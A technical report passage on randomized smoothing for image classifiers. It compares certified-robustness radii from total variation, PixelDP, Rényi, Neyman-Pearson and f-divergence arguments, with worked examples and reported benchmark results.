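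Fixing the noise is risky for a classifier that makes only one pass. An attacker who learns the noise z faces an ordinary deterministic network, f(x + z), and the risk bounds no longer apply because they require the draw to be unpredictable. Deriving the noise from the image with a secret key would give the same image the same answer every time, but changing one pixel by one brightness step would produce a new draw.

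Voting over many fixed samples is safer than answering with one random draw, but it again requires many passes per query. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a deterministic classifier that takes the majority vote over enough random samples, drawn in advance, has with high probability an adversarial loss closely related to that of the randomized classifier.

### Does randomness itself help?

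The risk bounds compare a randomized classifier's risk under attack with its risk when there is no attack. They do not show that a deterministic classifier would do worse, and researchers have disagreed about whether it would.

The best-known argument for randomness comes from Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They prove that for any deterministic classifier h₁, some random mixture of two classifiers has a lower adversarial risk. The mixture usually answers with h₁ and sometimes with h₂, the best response to the optimal attack on h₁. The theorem assumes two classes, an attacker who does not randomize, and a penalty on the attacker for either each image moved or the distance moved.

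The penalty is essential to the argument. With a penalty of λ per attacked image, an attacker gains 1 − λ by fooling a deterministic classifier. If the mixture uses the vulnerable classifier with probability α, the same attack gains only α − λ. Without a penalty, the attacker has no reason to leave any image unchanged, and the paper gives an example in which the deterministic classifier is the best response.

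*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* reaches a different conclusion for an attacker who faces no penalty. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) first prove that a mixture's adversarial risk equals the average risk of its members minus a *matching penny gap*. The gap is positive when an attacker can fool several members separately but not all with the same perturbation. In their extreme example, a single image lies at distance r from the boundary of every linear classifier in an infinite family, with one boundary in each direction. Each classifier alone has an adversarial risk of 1, but any given perturbation fools at most one of them, so the mixture that picks one at random has an adversarial risk of 0.

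A majority vote over that family is deterministic and also has an adversarial risk of 0. This is an instance of their second theorem: with two classes, every randomized classifier has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as robust. Let h(x) be the probability of label 1. Drawing a label from h is equivalent to drawing a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and returning label 1 if h(x) exceeds it. Against an image whose true label is 1, the attacker's best choice is the perturbation that makes h smallest, because it causes an error at every threshold where any permitted perturbation could cause one. The matching penny gap is therefore zero, and the randomized classifier's risk is the average of the risks at each threshold, so at least one threshold gives a deterministic classifier whose risk is no higher.

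For noise added to the input, the deterministic counterpart is a smoothed classifier whose threshold may differ from one half. The theorem does not give this threshold, and computing h(x) takes many passes, so the single-draw classifier can still be the better choice when only one pass is feasible. The theorem does not contradict the 2020 result, because that result assumes a penalty.

The experiments in favour of randomness are less convincing than the theorems. In 2020 a mixture of two networks by Pinot and colleagues kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ attack of 8 brightness steps, compared with 42% for a network trained on adversarial examples. They noted that their method gives no certified accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) report in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that later work found existing mixtures of this kind more vulnerable than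 first claimed.

The 2019 experiments with Gaussian noise probably also used too weak an attack. An ℓ∞ attack of about the same size left even the undefended network with 38% accuracy, whereas the longer attack of 2020 reduced an undefended network to zero. According to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, most defences that use random pre-processing have too little randomness to withstand even standard attacks. The risk bounds still hold, because they cover every attack of the permitted size.

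Lucas and colleagues go further and argue that the robustness of randomized defences comes from other parts of their design. When they attacked smoothed classifiers directly, fixed and fresh noise gave the same accuracy once each vote used about five noisy copies, which suggests that the robustness comes from averaging over nearby points. Their results are less clear for *DiffPure*, a defence that adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. Accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. Unpredictability seemed to help against that attack, but an attack that averaged over more draws might have closed the gap.

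With more than two classes, a randomized classifier can have a lower adversarial risk than any deterministic one. For example, three equally common images, one from each of three classes, might lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9r. The attacker can move any two of them to a common point, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier must mislabel at least one of the two images at their common point, so at most one of the three images is safe and the adversarial risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two possible labels with a fair coin is wrong at most half the time, so its risk is 1/2.

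In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study discrete data with more than two classes, and conclude that randomization can be crucial to robustness in this setting. In the triangle example, however, the classifier tosses the coin only where two classes conflict. Gaussian noise added to every image does not target those places, so the example is not evidence that the noise would bring the same improvement.

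## How large a margin keeps the majority vote from flipping

An attacker who makes the network err more often on noisy copies does not change the majority vote unless another label gets more votes than the leading one.

### The margin must exceed twice the shift

Suppose that perturbations of length up to r shift the output distribution by at most ε in total variation. Returning a particular label is an event, so the probability of each label changes by at most ε. Write p_A′ for the leading label's probability after the perturbation and p_i′ for that of any other label. Then

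p_A′ ≥ p_A − ε and p_i′ ≤ p_B + ε.

The leading label stays ahead of every rival if p_A − ε is greater than p_B + ε, which means

p_A − p_B > 2ε.

The margin needs a factor of 2 because a perturbation can move probability ε from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by 2ε. This is a shift of exactly ε in total variation, so no smaller margin is safe if only the total variation bound is known.

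Pinot and colleagues state this result in their 2021 paper with a margin of "at least 2ε", which allows ties. For example, if two labels have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the margin is exactly 2ε, and the attacker may be able to change the probabilities to (0.5, 0.5). The vote then has no unique winner, and a tie-breaking rule could return the wrong label. Requiring a margin strictly greater than 2ε excludes this case.

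On a labelled test set, the share of images that the vote gets right with a margin above 2ε is a certified accuracy at radius r. An attack can add errors only among the correctly labelled images with smaller margins. Pinot and colleagues overstate this when they conclude that the attacker can change only points where the classifier is "already inaccurate". At r = σ, for example, ε is 0.383 and the required margin is 0.766. An image with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12 has a margin of 0.76, which is just too small, although the network labels 88% of its noisy copies correctly.

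### A radius with a ceiling

Under Gaussian noise ε is 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1. Putting this into the margin rule and solving for r gives

r < 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + (p_A − p_B)/4),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The stop-sign photograph has a margin of 0.83, so its certified radius is about 1.09σ, or 0.55 at σ = 0.5.

The margin can't exceed 1, so the rule never certifies a radius larger than 2σ · Φ⁻¹(0.75), which is about 1.35σ. Certifying a radius of 1.0 therefore requires σ above 0.74, however good the network is.

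The ceiling applies even when p_A is 1, although the true radius is then infinite. Gaussian noise around x can reach the same regions as Gaussian noise around any other input x′, so a set of images with probability zero under one has probability zero under the other. Therefore, if f returns "stop sign" with probability 1 on noisy copies of x, it also does so on noisy copies of every x′.

The rule subtracts the same ε from every probability, where ε is the total variation distance, the largest change in any event's probability. At r = 1.35σ, the event that changes most has probability 0.75 around the original input and 0.25 around the altered one, so ε is 0.5. An event that starts at probability 1 cannot lose that much, but the rule subtracts 0.5 from it anyway. A better rule also has to limit relative changes in probability.

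### PixelDP's condition

Differential privacy limits relative changes through its factor e^ε. From here on, ε and δ are the privacy parameters. Lecuyer and colleagues average the network's softmax scores over noisy copies instead of counting labels, so they first have to show that privacy controls averages. If a score s always lies between 0 and 1, its average is the area under the curve Pr(s > t) as t runs from 0 to 1. Privacy bounds the height of this curve at every t, and the extra δ adds up to δ over an interval of length 1. Hence

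E[s(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[s(x′)] + δ.

A vote is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1, so the inequality also holds for label probabilities.

Let p_A and p_B now be the two highest expected scores. Applying the inequality from x to x′ limits the leader's fall, and applying it from x′ to x limits any rival's rise:

p_A′ ≥ e^(−ε) · (p_A − δ) and p_i′ ≤ e^ε · p_B + δ.

The leader keeps its place if the lower limit on p_A′ exceeds the upper limit on p_i′. Multiplying both sides by e^ε gives PixelDP's condition:

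p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

One factor of e^ε accounts for the possible drop in the leader's expected score, and the other for the possible rise in the rival's. Each change also adds a δ term. The condition already includes the largest effect δ can have, so δ is not the probability that the guarantee fails here, although privacy researchers often interpret it that way. If the expected scores were known exactly, the certificate would hold with certainty.

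For the stop-sign photograph with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.52 + 0.19 ≈ 0.70. The leading probability of 0.90 exceeds this, so the prediction is certified at the perturbation size for which the noise provides that ε and δ. Under the older noise formula that PixelDP used, this size is 0.39σ. Other values of ε and δ give other sizes at the same σ, and Lecuyer and colleagues certify each image at the largest size that passes.

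Setting ε to zero turns the condition into p_A − p_B > 2δ. This is the margin rule again, since δ is then the total variation distance. PixelDP could not cover this case because its noise formula requires infinite noise at ε = 0. The formula also holds only for ε up to 1, which limits the radius to about 0.57σ even when p_A = 1 and p_B = 0.

The noise formula causes this low ceiling, not the condition itself. Under Balle and Wang's exact relation for Gaussian noise, δ falls faster than e^ε grows, so (1 + e^ε)δ approaches zero as ε increases, at any r. A label with probability 1 would then satisfy the condition at every radius.

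### The smallest divergence that changes the winner

Li and colleagues calculate how far the output distribution would have to move before a different label could win the majority vote. They then certify every perturbation too small to move it that far.

Let P be the output distribution for x, and let Q be any distribution with a different winner. The task is to find the Q with the smallest Rényi divergence D_β(Q‖P), which means minimizing the sum of p_i^(1−β) · q_i^β over all labels. The cheapest way to unseat the leader is to bring it level with the runner-up, since going further only adds to the divergence. The remaining labels have no reason to change relative to one another, so each has q_i = c · p_i for a common factor c. The minimization then puts both tied labels at c · m, where

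m = ((p_A^(1−β) + p_B^(1−β)) / 2)^(1/(1−β)).

This m is a generalized mean. It lies between p_A and p_B and moves towards p_B as β rises. The probabilities in Q must sum to 1, so c = 1/(1 − p_A − p_B + 2m). (The appendix of the paper prints −2m in this denominator, but the final result is right.) Substituting these values reduces the divergence to log c. Any Q with a different winner therefore satisfies

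D_β(Q‖P) ≥ −log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2m).

By the data processing inequality, a perturbation of length r produces a divergence of at most βr²/(2σ²) under Gaussian noise. The label cannot change while this is below the threshold, which means

r < σ · √(−(2/β) · log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2m)).

Every order β above 1 gives a valid radius, so we can use the largest radius. For the stop sign, the best order is about 1.4, which gives a threshold of 0.92 and a radius of 1.15σ. As p_A approaches 1, m approaches zero and the radius under this rule grows without limit.

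It is safer to implement the formula from Li and colleagues' paper, because the restatement by Cohen and colleagues mistakenly gives the exponent 1/(1 − β) as 1 − β. Pinot and colleagues also have a Rényi rule, which applies Hölder's inequality separately to the leader and the runner-up. It gives a radius of only 0.86σ for the stop sign, partly because it does not use the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. All of these radii are smaller than the exact radius for Gaussian noise, which Cohen and colleagues later proved.

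### Laplace noise and the ℓ1 norm

If the noise is Laplace with scale λ and the attacker's limit is an ℓ1 norm, the same method gives a much simpler answer. Letting β go to infinity moves m to p_B, and Li and colleagues obtain

r < −λ · log(1 − p_A + p_B).

This radius can also be derived without the Rényi divergence. Moving Laplace noise by an ℓ1 distance r multiplies its density by at most M = e^(r/λ) at any point, so no label's probability can grow by more than a factor of M. The combined probability of all labels except the leader can rise from 1 − p_A to at most M(1 − p_A), which leaves the leader with at least 1 − M(1 − p_A). The runner-up can rise to at most M · p_B. The leader therefore stays ahead if M < 1/(1 − p_A + p_B), and taking logarithms gives the formula. For the stop sign, the radius is 1.77λ.

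With two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A, so the radius becomes −λ · log(2(1 − p_A)). *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves that p_A alone cannot guarantee a larger ℓ1 radius. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the same radius by treating certification as an optimization problem.

PixelDP can also use Laplace noise, which gives ε = r/λ and δ = 0. The condition then reduces to p_A > e^(2r/λ) · p_B, so the radius is (λ/2) · log(p_A/p_B). With two labels, this radius is always smaller than Li and colleagues' radius, and it is close to half of it when p_A is near 1.

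With many labels, PixelDP's radius can instead be larger than Li and colleagues'. If the top label has probability 0.5 and no other label has more than 0.001, PixelDP's radius is 3.1λ and Li and colleagues' is 0.69λ. Li and colleagues' argument limits only how much probabilities can grow, so it must cover the case where the top label's probability moves almost entirely to hundreds of unlikely labels. PixelDP's condition also limits how much the top label's probability can shrink. Both radii are valid, so a program can use the larger one.

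Yang and colleagues report that the two-label formula with Laplace noise gave certified accuracies of 61% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ImageNet at ℓ1 radius 0.5.

### What the first certificates achieved

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five sets of images: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and handwritten digits (MNIST). They chose a design size L for each network and set the noise to give ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 for ℓ2 perturbations of that size, on the 0–1 pixel scale. The noise went in after the first layer, whose sensitivity they held to at most 1. Clean accuracy fell as the noise increased:

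| Design size L | Noise σ | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 0 | 77.5% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | – | 93.3% | 73.4% | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 68.3% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 57.7% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 79.6% | 98.2% |
| 1.0 | 2.54 | 37.7% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 28.2% | 11% |

On ImageNet, the network with L = 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% at radius 0.09, and the one with L = 0.3 had 40% at radius 0.2. These were the first certified accuracies on a dataset of that size. They cover very small perturbations. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.09 can change a single colour value by 23 brightness steps out of 255.

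More noise improved certified accuracy only at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, the network with L = 0.03 was best up to radius 0.03. The network with L = 0.1 was best from there to 0.14, above which the network with L = 0.3 did better than it. This last change is probably due to the ceiling of 0.57σ on the certified radius, which is about 0.145 at L = 0.1 however stable the network's predictions are.

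The networks withstood known attacks much larger than their certified radii. Under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 on 1,000 ImageNet images, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 11%, while the network with L = 0.1 stayed above 60%, even though its largest certified radius is less than a third of that size. A stronger attack might have narrowed the gap between certified and observed robustness, but much of the gap came from the looseness of the certified radius, as later, larger radii for the same kind of noise confirm.

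Lecuyer and colleagues also considered a system that acts only on certified predictions. On CIFAR-10, more than 60% of images had a certified radius above 0.05, and the network labelled 93.9% of those correctly. This approach suits an application that can pass the remaining images to a person.

Li and colleagues used small convolutional networks, with two convolutional layers for MNIST and seven for CIFAR-10. They compared their certificates with an earlier method that bounds a network's outputs by linear programming and trains the network to improve that bound. The earlier method could use either one network or a cascade of several. The table gives certified accuracy at the stated ℓ2 radius, with clean accuracy in brackets:

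| Method | MNIST, radius 1.58 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 69.0% (98.9%) | 65.6% (80.5%) |
| Linear programming, one network | 43.5% (88.2%) | 53.0% (61.2%) |
| Linear programming, cascade | 74.6% (81.4%) | 58.7% (68.8%) |

The cascade certified more digits, but its clean accuracy was 17 percentage points lower. On CIFAR-10, the noise-based method certified more images and had higher clean accuracy.

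The MNIST figure of 69.0% at radius 1.58 is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. Li and colleagues also write that with σ = 0.7, their usual noise level for MNIST, the method guarantees 51% accuracy at radius 1.4. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so the two figures cannot belong to the same classifier. The higher figure may come from a different noise level, but Li and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

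Their certified accuracies were higher than PixelDP's on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Part of the improvement came from stability training, which penalizes a network for changing its scores when noise is added. The formula also helped. In a simulation over many values of p_A and p_B, with no network involved, it always gave a larger radius than PixelDP's. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at more than five times the radius at which PixelDP had certified 59%.

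### From average error to certified accuracy

The margin rule also relates the single-draw classifier's risk R to the majority vote's certified accuracy. The derivation below is original to this report. Let ε again be the bound on the shift in total variation, and assume ε < 1/2.

For an image x with true label y, let e(x) be the probability that a single draw is wrong. If e(x) is below 1/2 − ε, the true label has a probability above 1/2 + ε, and all the other labels together have less than 1/2 − ε. The margin then exceeds 2ε, so the vote is correct and certified. Any image without a correct certificate therefore has an error probability of at least 1/2 − ε.

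Markov's inequality limits how many such images there can be. If they make up a share s of the total, they alone contribute at least s(1/2 − ε) to the average error, so s(1/2 − ε) ≤ R. Hence

certified accuracy ≥ 1 − R/(1/2 − ε).

With R = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the share of images without a correct certificate is at most 0.05/0.4 = 12.5%, so certified accuracy is at least 87.5%. Under Gaussian noise, ε = 0.1 gives a radius of about 0.25σ.

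The bound takes little compute to evaluate, because one noisy copy of each test image is enough to estimate R, but it weakens quickly as R grows. For a network with R = 0.18, like the CIFAR-10 networks of Pinot and colleagues, it guarantees a certified accuracy of 55% at ε = 0.1 and 0% once ε reaches 0.32, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.82σ. The bound also doesn't identify which images are certified.

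Measuring each image's margin usually gives a higher certified accuracy, because Markov's inequality allows for the least favourable distribution of errors. Certified accuracy in the example would be exactly 87.5% only if one image in eight had an error probability of exactly 0.4 and the network labelled every noisy copy of the others correctly. Real errors tend to be concentrated on fewer images. If the network always mislabels 4% of the images and errs on about 1% of the noisy copies of the rest, R is still 0.05, but certified accuracy is 96%.

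The derivation also treats all wrong labels as one rival. Suppose the true label has probability 0.55 and three wrong labels have probability 0.15 each. The total error probability of 0.45 is above the limit of 0.4, so the average-error bound counts the image as uncertified. But the image's margin is 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40, twice what the rule requires at ε = 0.1, so measuring p_A and p_B separately would certify it.

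## Computing the largest radius the class probabilities allow

The margin rules measure the difference between two sets of noisy images with a single number, a divergence, and then allow for every change in the output distribution consistent with that number. Gaussian noise cannot produce some of those changes. Since we know both noise distributions completely, we can instead look for the exact worst case, which is the base classifier that returns the leading label least often around the altered input x′, among all those that return it with probability p_A around x.

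### The worst classifier that fits the probabilities

Suppose a randomized transform can produce only three images, with these probabilities:

| Image | Probability around x | Probability around x′ | Ratio of x′ to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |

The base classifier returns "stop sign" with probability 0.9 around x. To make that label as rare as possible around x′, we assign it to images in order of increasing ratio until their probabilities around x add up to 0.9. Images 1 and 2 contribute 0.8. Image 3 contributes the other 0.1, so the worst classifier labels it "stop sign" half the time. Around x′ the label then has probability 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. Subtracting the total variation distance, 0.2, from 0.9 would have guaranteed only 0.7.

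The *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, a 1933 result from the theory of statistical tests, shows that no other assignment gives a lower probability around x′. Let S be the set of images whose ratio is at most some threshold k, and let p_A be its probability around x. To turn S into any other set with at least that probability, we must add images with at least as much probability around x as those we remove. The added images have ratios above k and the removed images have ratios of at most k, so the exchange cannot lower the probability around x′.

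Neyman and Pearson studied how to decide which of two distributions produced a single observation, given a limit on false alarms. The best test reports the second distribution whenever the ratio of the observation's likelihood under the second to its likelihood under the first exceeds a threshold. Cohen and colleagues treat the base classifier as such a test, in which any label other than the leading one counts as a report that the image came from x′.

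### Half-spaces under Gaussian noise

Let r be the length of the perturbation. For a noisy image z, let s be its distance from x measured along the direction from x to x′. Dividing one Gaussian density by the other gives the ratio

q(z)/p(z) = exp(rs/σ² − r²/(2σ²)).

The ratio depends on z only through s and rises with s, so ordering the images by ratio is the same as ordering them by position along the line from x to x′. The worst base classifier returns the leading label on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, a region called a *half-space*.

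Around x, the position s is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A half-space with probability p_A thus ends at s = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Around x′ the mean of s is r, so the probability of the same half-space is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and for every base classifier

p_A′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

The same argument limits how far a rival can rise. The worst case for a label with probability p_B is a half-space at the opposite end, where the ratio is highest, and this gives

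p_B′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).

The leader stays ahead if the first bound exceeds the second. Because Φ is an increasing function, we can compare the expressions inside it, and solving for r gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For the stop-sign photograph, with probabilities 0.90 and 0.07, the radius is 1.38σ, compared with 1.09σ from the total variation rule and 1.15σ from the Rényi rule. At r = σ, "stop sign" has probability at least 0.61 and "yield sign" at most 0.32; the total variation bounds were 0.52 and 0.45. If we know only p_A, we use 1 − p_A as the upper bound on the runner-up's probability, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is 1.28σ here.

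*Textbook accounts* often explain the guarantee by the gap between the two probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for instance, says that a large enough gap forces the same class to remain the most likely one nearby. That is correct, but the gap alone does not determine the radius. Three predictions with a margin of 0.40 show the difference:

| p_A | p_B | Total variation rule | Exact radius |
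|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.51σ | 0.52σ |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.51σ | 0.76σ |
| 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.51σ | 1.05σ |

The last prediction has the largest radius even though its top label gets less than half of the votes, because the other labels are all so rare that only a large perturbation could make one of them common. A program that replaces p_B with 1 − p_A cannot certify this prediction.

### When the radius is tight

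Cohen and colleagues state the result as two theorems. In the first, g returns the leading label for every perturbation shorter than R. The base classifier can be any function, deterministic or random. The formula remains valid with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, provided the lower bound is at least as large as the upper bound. The bounds are useful in practice because a program can only estimate the probabilities.

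The second theorem shows that the radius is *tight*. If the lower bound on p_A and the upper bound on p_B add up to at most 1, then for every perturbation longer than R there is a base classifier that fits both bounds and whose majority vote changes. The proof constructs this classifier by combining the two worst cases. The classifier returns the leading label in the half-space at one end, the runner-up in the half-space at the other, and other labels in the slab between them. When the perturbation is longer than R, the runner-up becomes more probable than the leading label. If the bounds add up to more than 1, replacing the upper bound on p_B with 1 minus the lower bound on p_A gives a larger radius.

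The construction needs enough other labels to fill the slab. This is never a problem with exact probabilities, but it can be with loose bounds. Suppose there are only two labels, and we know that p_A is at least 0.80 and p_B is at most 0.15. Since there is no third label to take the remaining 0.05, the bound on p_B implies that p_A is at least 0.85, which raises the radius from 0.94σ to 1.04σ.

The radius R is tight in the sense that these two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger one under this noise. An attack just beyond R may still fail against a particular network. For example, the radius of 0.67σ for the random classifier from the first section is tight even though its majority vote never changes, because an attack just beyond that radius can change the majority vote of a half-space classifier with the same probability of 0.75.

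For a linear classifier with two labels, the certified radius equals the true one. Suppose x lies at distance d from the flat boundary. A noisy copy stays on the same side with probability p_A = Φ(d/σ), so the formula gives σΦ⁻¹(Φ(d/σ)) = d. Smoothing does not change this classifier's decisions, so d is also the distance to the smoothed classifier's boundary. Adding noise does not change the radius, because the increase in σ and the fall in p_A cancel.

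The worst classifier also depends on the direction of the attack. A half-space that fails for one perturbation is unaffected by perturbations of any length parallel to its boundary. The two probabilities contain no information about which direction is dangerous, so the certified radius must be the same in every direction, which makes the certified region a ball. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) certifies larger regions by using additional information about the smoothed classifier.

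### A second proof from a limit on the slope

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) derive the same radius in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* by bounding how quickly a smoothed probability can change. Let p(x) be the probability of one label when noise is added to x. They prove that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is *Lipschitz* with constant 1/σ, meaning that moving x by a distance r changes Φ⁻¹(p(x)) by at most r/σ.

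For the stop sign, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.07) is −1.48, so the two labels' values differ by 2.76. For every σ that the attacker moves the image, the first value can fall by at most 1 and the second can rise by at most 1. The values therefore cannot become equal until the attacker has moved the image by at least 1.38σ.

To prove the Lipschitz property, we bound the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) in any direction. The slope of p in that direction is 1/σ times the average of f(x + σX) · X_u, where f is 1 when the base classifier returns the label and 0 otherwise, X is standard Gaussian noise, and X_u is its component in that direction. An exchange argument like the one above shows that, for a fixed value of p, this average is largest when f is 1 exactly where X_u is largest, which is again a half-space. The maximum equals the standard normal density at Φ⁻¹(p). By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) is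 the slope of p divided by this same density, so it is at most 1/σ.

The largest possible slope of p itself therefore depends on p:

| Probability p | Largest slope of p |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40/σ |
| 0.90 | 0.18/σ |
| 0.99 | 0.03/σ |

A probability near 1 can fall only slowly at first. A simpler proof could instead use the largest slope, 1/(σ√(2π)) or about 0.40/σ, everywhere. Two labels with margin m would then have a radius of about 1.25mσ, which is at most 1.25σ. Salman and colleagues give a slope limit twice as large, √(2/π) for σ = 1, because their proof bounds the absolute value of f without using the fact that f cannot be negative. They also write that the simple and exact methods agree for small margins. This is true with the smaller limit, but with theirs the simple radius is only half the exact one.

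The proof applies to any function with values between 0 and 1, so it covers votes as well as softmax scores averaged over noisy copies of the input, as in PixelDP. Cohen and colleagues note that Levine, Singla and Feizi also published this general result in 2019.

### Every test between two images

Differential privacy gives a third way to compute the radius. The (ε, δ) definition limits how well an observer can tell two inputs apart, but a single pair of numbers describes that limit only roughly. Dong and colleagues replaced the pair with a curve called the *trade-off function*. Consider a test of whether a noisy image came from x or from the attacked image x′. A false alarm is a report of x′ when the truth is x, and a miss is a report of x when the truth is x′. The trade-off function T(α) is the lowest possible miss rate among all tests with a false-alarm rate of α.

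For Gaussian noise and a perturbation of length r it is

T(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ).

At r = σ, a test that raises a false alarm 10% of the time misses at least 61% of the altered images. At r = 0, it would miss 90%, because it could do no better than random guessing.

A base classifier's labels provide such tests. One test reports an attack whenever the label is not "stop sign". Its false-alarm rate around the original photograph is 0.10, so its miss rate, the probability of "stop sign" around x′, is at least 0.61. Another reports an attack whenever the label is "yield sign". Its false-alarm rate is 0.07, so its miss rate is at least 0.68, and the probability of "yield sign" around x′ is at most 0.32. The half-space argument gave the same bounds.

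Lyu and colleagues generalize this by showing that the leading label stays the same if T(1 − p_A) is greater than 1 − T(p_B). They print the condition with "greater than or equal to", which allows a tie, so a program should use the strict version. Substituting the Gaussian curve for T and solving for r gives Cohen and colleagues' radius.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses this form of privacy for a defence that removes noise with an image-generating model. Its statement of the Gaussian case, which adds noise to a model's output, contains a slip. The paper limits the squared distance between the outputs for two neighbouring inputs to r, but the noise formula requires the distance itself to be at most r.

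The curve T is equivalent to the complete set of (ε, δ) pairs. Let δ(ε) be the smallest δ that holds for a given ε, a function called the *privacy profile*. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) shows how to certify with it directly. For any real ε,

p_A′ ≥ e^(−ε) · (p_A − δ(ε)),

and the best ε gives the exact worst case. That ε can be negative. With p_A = 0.90 and r = 1.28σ, for example, it is −0.82. A negative ε limits how much the other labels can gain, not how much the leader can lose. In this example their combined probability can rise from 0.10 to at most 2.27 × 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.50, which is exactly where the majority vote becomes a tie.

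The profile has a practical advantage when a system uses several kinds of randomness. The 2026 paper, for example, uses random training and noise on the test image to certify predictions against an attacker who changes both the training data and the image. Trade-off functions describe such combinations exactly, but the combined curve is often infeasible to compute when the mechanisms differ. Numerical methods from privacy research can combine the profiles instead. A single (ε, δ) pair or a Rényi bound is also easy to combine but gives a weaker certificate.

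### Certificates for other distributions

The ordering by likelihood ratio does not depend on the noise being Gaussian. For any transform with known probabilities, a program can proceed as follows:

1. Compute the ratio of the probability around x′ to the probability around x for every possible outcome.
2. Assign the leading label to the outcomes with the lowest ratios until their probability around x reaches p_A, splitting the last outcome if necessary.
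3. Add up the probabilities of those outcomes around x′. The total is the lowest possible p_A′.
4. Do the same for the runner-up, starting with the highest ratios, to find the highest possible p_B′.
5. Repeat this for the worst x′ in the threat model.

The last step is easy for Gaussian noise because only the length of the perturbation matters. For other noise, perturbations of the same length can produce different ratios, so the designer has to prove which one is worst.

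*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* reaches the same bound by optimization. The unknown is the base classifier, which may be any function with values between 0 and 1, and the constraint is that its average around x equals p_A. Attaching a multiplier k to this constraint gives the *dual* problem, which has only one unknown number:

p_A′ ≥ max over k ≥ 0 of [k · p_A − ∫ (k · p(z) − q(z))₊ dz],

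where (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. With k = 1, the integral is the total variation distance, so the total variation bound is one member of this family. With k = e^(−ε), the expression is the privacy-profile bound. For Gaussian noise with p_A = 0.90 and r = 1.28σ, k = 1 guarantees only 0.42, while the best choice, k = 2.27, gives the exact value of 0.50.

Every k gives a valid bound, so a search that stops too early gives a smaller certified radius but never a false one. The integral must still be correct, so if a program estimates it by sampling, the certificate has to allow for the sampling error.

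The paper recovers the Gaussian radius in this way, along with the ℓ1 radius for Laplace noise derived for two labels in the previous section. It also gives the leading label's lowest possible probability at every distance. With Laplace noise of scale b and p_A = 0.90, that minimum is 0.73 at an ℓ1 distance of b, 0.50 at 1.61b and 0.34 at 2b.

Sometimes even the ratio of the two distributions is unavailable, and only a bound on a divergence between them is known. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham et al., 2020) develops certificates for this case. An *f-divergence* is the average, over the original distribution, of a convex function h applied to the likelihood ratio, where h(1) = 0. (The f in the name is unrelated to the base classifier.) Choosing h(u) = |u − 1|/2 gives total variation, and h(u) = u log u gives the Kullback-Leibler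 divergence.

The worst case is now the likelihood ratio that most reduces the leader's advantage over its rival without exceeding the divergence limit, which we write as D. *CRFL* (2021) restates the dual problem in terms of p_A and p_B. The prediction is certified if some λ ≥ 0 and κ make the following expression positive:

κ − λD − p_A · h*(κ − 1) − p_B · h*(κ + 1) − (1 − p_A − p_B) · h*(κ),

where h*(u) is the largest value of uv − λh(v) over all v ≥ 0. The three terms with h* correspond to images that receive the leading label, the rival and any other label. The problem is convex and has two unknown numbers, however many pixels the image has.

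For the Kullback-Leibler divergence one can solve it by hand. The label cannot change if the divergence is below

−log(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²).

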